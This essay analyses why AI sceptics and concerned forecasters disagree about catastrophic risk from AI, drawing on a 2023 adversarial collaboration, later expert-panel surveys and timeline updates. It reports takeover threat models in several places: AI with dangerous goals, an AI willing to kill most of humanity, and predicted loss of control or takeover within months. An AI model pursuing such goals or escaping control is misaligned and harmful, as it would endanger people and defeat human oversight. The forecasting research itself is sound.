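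A third disagreement was about whether killing everyone would stay difficult for an advanced AI. Sceptics stressed that people live in many remote places and under very different conditions. Riley thought an AI prepared to kill 60% of humanity would very likely have no reason to spare the rest.

Finally, they expected different things from society. Sceptics thought people would notice AI causing harm and shut it down, and Blake thought the concerned group underestimated humanity's instinct for self-preservation. Teshi, who was concerned, called the leading laboratories "reckless" and said they neglected even simple safety measures.

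### Where each side starts

The organisers thought that disagreements having little to do with AI lay behind these four questions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was that AI would kill everyone, while the concerned group thought it was that people would go on living safely alongside something much smarter than they are.

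Both sides agree that long chains of specific events are improbable. The sceptics argue that catastrophe would require such a chain, while the concerned group argues that avoiding catastrophe would. Teshi called these arguments "default-success" and "default-failure" respectively.

The sceptics, however, were also more suspicious of theoretical arguments. Gus had discussed enough thought experiments at college to treat them with "a high degree of skepticism". A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that this difference might come from the positions people were defending rather than their temperaments. Someone who predicts a break with history needs a theory of why the future will be different, while someone who expects continuity can point to the record. Another commenter agreed but thought that this didn't make the theories any more reliable, because long arguments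 about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to persuade people chosen for their good forecasting records.

A third commenter asked whether the concerned group also trusts long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If its members trust such arguments only on AI, they may be making an exception for a conclusion they already hold. The institute has listed this as a question for future research.

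### How much weight the results can bear

The collaboration tested people who were unusually hard to persuade. The sceptics had already heard four months of debate in the tournament, and anyone it had persuaded to give an estimate above 1% would not have qualified. Their firmness is weak evidence about people who haven't made up their minds. At the Harvard talk, Kestin and Soares found large changes among newcomers after little more than an hour, and almost none among self-described experts.

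The groups also had only 11 people each. A group's median was therefore its sixth-highest answer, so the sceptics' move from 0.10% to 0.12% could reflect one or two people adjusting a very small number. Each group was also divided over whether rapid economic growth would be a worrying sign. The organisers asked participants how they would react if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Ten said it would make them more worried about catastrophe, eight said less worried and four said neither.

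Open Philanthropy paid for the project, recommended some of the concerned participants and suggested reading for the sceptics. Its involvement probably helped the concerned side present its case well, which makes the sceptics' resistance more notable. But it may also have filled the concerned group with people from one school of thought.

The forecasts about cruxes are less reliable than the headline estimates. One question concerned two AI disasters by 2030, the second deadlier or costlier than the first. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant said this would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 37%. When they spent about an hour on nearly the same question, their estimate was 17%, lower than the one they gave for the case where the disasters didn't happen. Participants may not know how they would react to events they haven't seen.

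Another possible objection is that the sceptics doubted only literal extinction. Wesley, a concerned participant, said one of the sceptics' best arguments was that killing "literally 100% of people" is very hard, and that the question would resolve as "no" if a few survived. That is wrong about the question, because a catastrophe with survivors would still count if humanity never recovered. The organisers tested the objection by asking how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median was 1% among the sceptics and 32% among the concerned. In log-odds, this gap is about 30% smaller than the one for existential catastrophe, so doubts about killing the last survivors explain some, but not most, of the disagreement.

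It also isn't unusual for an adversarial collaboration to end without agreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects. Asked whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. The participants in this project had no way to test who was right about 2100, whereas scholars in many fields can at least run an experiment together.

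### What this means for the four explanations

Vague questions can't be the main cause of the gap. Everyone in the collaboration answered the same question, with the same long definition and deadline, and the sceptics' median still differed from the worried group's by a factor of 167. The answer format might matter if it affects sceptics and worried people differently, as the "1 in X" experiment on the public suggests it could. The choice of outcome and deadline affects the gap far more than the debate did. People who disagree about extinction this century may agree much more than they realise about whether AI will eventually do great harm.

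Different views of what AI will be like explain part of the disagreement. Sceptics gave more weight to AI remaining a tool, and the dispute about dangerous goals was one of the largest. But they also gave weight to futures in which AI systems act as agents and people or other AI systems successfully control them, and they didn't expect AI to stay weak. Someone could fully accept that AI systems will act as agents and still agree with the sceptics about timing, how hard it would be to kill everyone, or how society would respond.

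The two conjunctive structures match how participants described their own reasoning, but eight weeks of exposure to both arguments changed few minds. This suggests that people choose a structure based on what they already expect to happen by default, and that the structure then makes their estimates more extreme.

Trust within communities could explain why the debates achieved so little. Members of each group would change their minds if people like them did, but would be swayed much less if the other side did. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly reasonable, because when people whose judgement you respect change their minds, they have probably seen new evidence. But members would give the same answers if they were conforming to their group.

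According to Longterm Wiki, people in the tournament who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of existential risk. Worried people may have a distorted view of what others think. It's also possible that people assumed others thought as they did, which would have made those with low estimates better predictors because low estimates were common in this tournament. To separate the effect of evidence from that of conformity, researchers could show people the same new finding about AI, but tell only half of them which well-known experts had changed their minds because of it.

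## Have progress and track records since 2022 narrowed the gap?

AI has progressed faster since 2022 than most forecasters expected, and the experts and superforecasters on a large standing panel now expect similar progress in the future. There is much less evidence that people have come to agree about the chance of catastrophe.

Different expectations of progress could in principle produce a huge gap by themselves. Suppose two people both give catastrophe a 25% chance if AI progresses fast and no chance if it progresses slowly. If one gives fast progress a 0.4% chance and the other gives it 80%, their overall estimates of catastrophe are 0.1% and 20%. If they were both asked to assume fast progress, they would both answer 25%. An observation ten times as likely under fast progress as under slow would also bring them closer together, raising their estimates to about 1% and 24% and reducing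 the ratio between them from 200 to 25.

If the two people already agreed about the pace of AI and disagreed about what powerful systems would do, the same observation would barely affect the gap.

### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of the persuasion tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by then. They covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

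| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Each ratio measures how strongly a result favours the experts' expectations over the superforecasters'. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios, and together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the same improvements in language models probably caused all four. If AI could have won gold only when the other three results also happened, the combined ratio would be just 3.7.

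Experts expected more progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, and their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median was 32 times too high and the experts' 60 times. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Experts foresaw more of the progress in AI, but their larger errors on hydrogen and carbon capture are a reason for caution about trusting AI experts on that basis.

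Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute says this is because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. But a no-change rule predicts AI benchmarks poorly, and it would give a catastrophe no chance until one occurred.

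### Why short-run accuracy is a poor test of long-run estimates

The institute found no correlation between short-run accuracy and estimates of existential risk, but it analysed superforecasters and experts together, so the result does not establish whether the more accurate AI experts were more or less worried than their colleagues. The analysis could also have missed a weak relationship. With at most 169 participants, a correlation had to exceed about 0.15 to be significant, and scores based on 38 questions depend a lot on luck.

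More participants would not solve the main problem, which is that people with very different estimates for 2100 can make the same forecasts for 2025. A few years without a catastrophe are even weaker evidence than a decade without one. If one person spreads a 20% risk evenly over the rest of the century and another spreads a 0.1% risk the same way, three safe years favour the second person by a likelihood ratio of only 1.009. If the first person expects the danger to begin after 2030, those years favour neither.

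Benchmarks can narrow the gap only if the two people disagree about progress, and in the tournament that disagreement seems too small to explain the gap. Superforecasters gave a 75% chance, and experts 85%, that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If AI could cause extinction only in those futures, dividing each group's median for extinction by its chance of AGI gives the risk once AGI exists, which is about 0.5% for the superforecasters (0.38/0.75) and 3.5% for the AI experts (3/0.85). The experts' estimate is still 7 times the superforecasters', compared with 7.9 times before the adjustment. The calculation is rough because different people answered the two questions and an early arrival might be more dangerous than a late one. Still, most of the gap seems to come from what the groups thought AGI would do once it existed.

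The next large set of questions resolves in 2030 and includes a better test of who understood the pace of AI. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would say by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave 9%. The result will favour the experts by nine to one if he does, but the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one if he doesn't.

### Estimates that assume a speed of progress

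Researchers can also remove disagreement about speed by telling everyone to assume the same speed. The expert panel did this in its ninth wave, held from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Panelists estimated the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI in each scenario. The middle column below shows the panel's answers to the same question with no speed assumed, from the Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

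| Median expert's estimate | Slow progress | No assumed speed | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The median estimate for 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. For 2030 it is more than 12 times as high, since a catastrophe that soon would depend heavily on what AI can do in the next few years. But few experts today are certain that progress will be slow, so learning that it will be rapid would change their estimates by less. If the medians were one person's answers, that person's estimate for 2100 would only double, from 5% to 10%.

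The two groups' estimates in the 2023 adversarial collaboration differed by a factor of about 170. If all the sceptics had expected slow progress and all the concerned participants rapid progress, and if speed affected their estimates as much as it affects the panel's median, speed would account for about a third of that gap in log-odds. The comparison is loose because the collaboration asked about existential catastrophe, which is much worse than the death of a tenth of humanity. Speed might matter more for the worse outcome, but its effect in log-odds would have to be about three times as large to explain the whole gap.

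The medians also don't show whether experts agreed more when they assumed the same speed of progress. Every panelist's estimate could be five times higher in one scenario than in the other, and the ratios between their estimates would stay the same. If expectations of progress were the main source of disagreement, answers within each scenario would be much closer together than answers given without an assumed speed. The panel's founding paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), attributes roughly half of the variation in its forecasts to disagreement between experts, but those forecasts were mostly about AI's abilities, adoption and effects.

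Panelists' written explanations suggest that they would still disagree considerably even if they agreed on how fast AI will progress. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures first. Carlsmith and Soares had the same dispute in 2021 over whether the world would get a warning and use it.

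Panelists also disagreed about which catastrophes to attribute to AI. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed 67% of the total risk of global catastrophe this century to AI, compared with about 30% in the slow one. Panelists who gave high shares thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to disaster that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it, while those who gave low shares saw most other dangers as largely separate from AI. Two people who expect the same engineered pandemic could therefore give different estimates of AI risk, depending on how much help from AI they think its makers would need.

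### Smaller disasters

Experts and superforecasters agree much more about smaller disasters. Respondents in the ninth wave estimated the chance that an event driven by AI will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

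Superforecasters' low estimates in 2022 were for extreme outcomes, and they don't give low estimates for every harm involving AI. The panel's experts also distinguish sharply between the two, with a median of 2% for a global catastrophe by 2050, about a thirtieth of their median for the smaller event. Anyone estimating the risk of catastrophe has to judge how often a disaster that kills 50 people could grow into one that kills hundreds of millions, and there is no record of AI disasters to learn this from.

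A smaller disaster would therefore do little to settle which group is right about catastrophe. If one happens by 2050, it will favour the superforecasters' forecast over the experts' by a ratio of only about 1.13 (70/62). Details such as whether people noticed the problem early and stopped it could be more useful.

Even at this lower level of harm, surveys can give very different impressions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study from late 2025 in which 272 experts assessed 24 risks from AI over three rounds. They thought that if the world carried on as usual, 18 of those risks each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophic outcome would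 be 85%.

The panel's experts, by contrast, gave a one in four chance that their smaller event, if it happened by 2050, would happen by 2031. Combined with their 62% estimate for 2050, this implies a chance of about 16% by 2031. Both studies count losses of $100 billion, but the first included gradual harms, such as inequality and unemployment, that might not qualify as an event, and its risks surely overlap. Asking about 24 dangers separately may also have raised its estimates, as support theory would predict.

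### How timelines have moved

In April and May 2026, the panel's eighth wave repeated a question from the previous summer, asking panelists to predict AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards are at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups more than halved in nine months. But about three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, and 11% lowered it by more than one point.

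On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. The panel defined artificial general intelligence as an affordable commercial system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Superforecasters also expected AI to reach an 80% success rate by 2028 on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, while experts expected this by 2030.

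Both groups may still be underestimating AI progress. When the eighth wave began, AI could complete tasks of about an hour and a half at that success rate, and the groups' median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 and 3.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

*AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found the same pattern in 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years.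 Todd, who is on the panel, had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. But most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Three months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's timelines only slightly.

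A much larger change followed in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive the group had made with its model, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by then. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now think that a "superhuman AI researcher", a system so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without AI, will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

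These forecasts are still far from the panel's. Lifland and colleagues put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35–65%. The median panelist's answers imply only about a 20% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2039, even though the panel's definition is less demanding. Timing may explain some of the difference, since the panelists answered six months before METR's estimate. But other people who read that estimate reacted less strongly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should shorten, but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) also notes that many sceptics remain.

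### Have risk estimates moved too?

Estimates of catastrophe show no comparable shift in the available surveys. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median for a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 12%. The panel's experts gave 5% for nearly the same outcome in 2026, but the panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, so the lower figure doesn't show that anyone became less worried. Among people who work on AI risk, the medians were 20% and 30% on Rob Bensinger's two questions in 2021, and 25% at the summit in February 2026. Those questions also differed, but the surveys would probably have shown a dramatic rise in concern. None of these surveys is recent enough to include reactions to METR's November estimate.

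Shorter timelines don't necessarily imply much higher estimates of catastrophe by 2100. The median panelist already gives artificial general intelligence (AGI) an 80% chance of arriving by then. If catastrophe requires AGI and is equally likely whenever AGI arrives, raising that 80% to 100% would raise a 5% estimate of catastrophe to only 6.25%. To justify a larger increase, a forecaster would have to believe that earlier arrival is more dangerous. Lifland and colleagues believe this because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher by 2027.

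AI systems' forecasts show more directly how estimates respond to progress. In September 2026, the four models in the Automated AI Risk Outlook had a median of 12.3% for a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, more than twice the panel's figure. The Forecasting Research Institute asked each model to predict the best score on an index of AI capabilities six months later, then to assume a score it had given only a one in four chance of being exceeded. Under that assumption, the forecasts of catastrophe by 2030 were 1.42 times as high. The models differed from one another by more than that, with estimates for 2050 ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%.

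Progress can also lower estimates if it prompts governments to act, as it did for some concerned participants in 2023. The panel's median expert and median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the ninth wave closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but this did not meet the question's conditions because the models were already public. Someone who expects such measures to work might not raise their estimate even if AI advances faster than they predicted.

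In 2023, Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% but attached no date to it. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that in September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". By November, according to Mowshowitz, he thought AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. He clearly thinks the danger is closer than he did in 2023, but he could still put the total chance at 22%.
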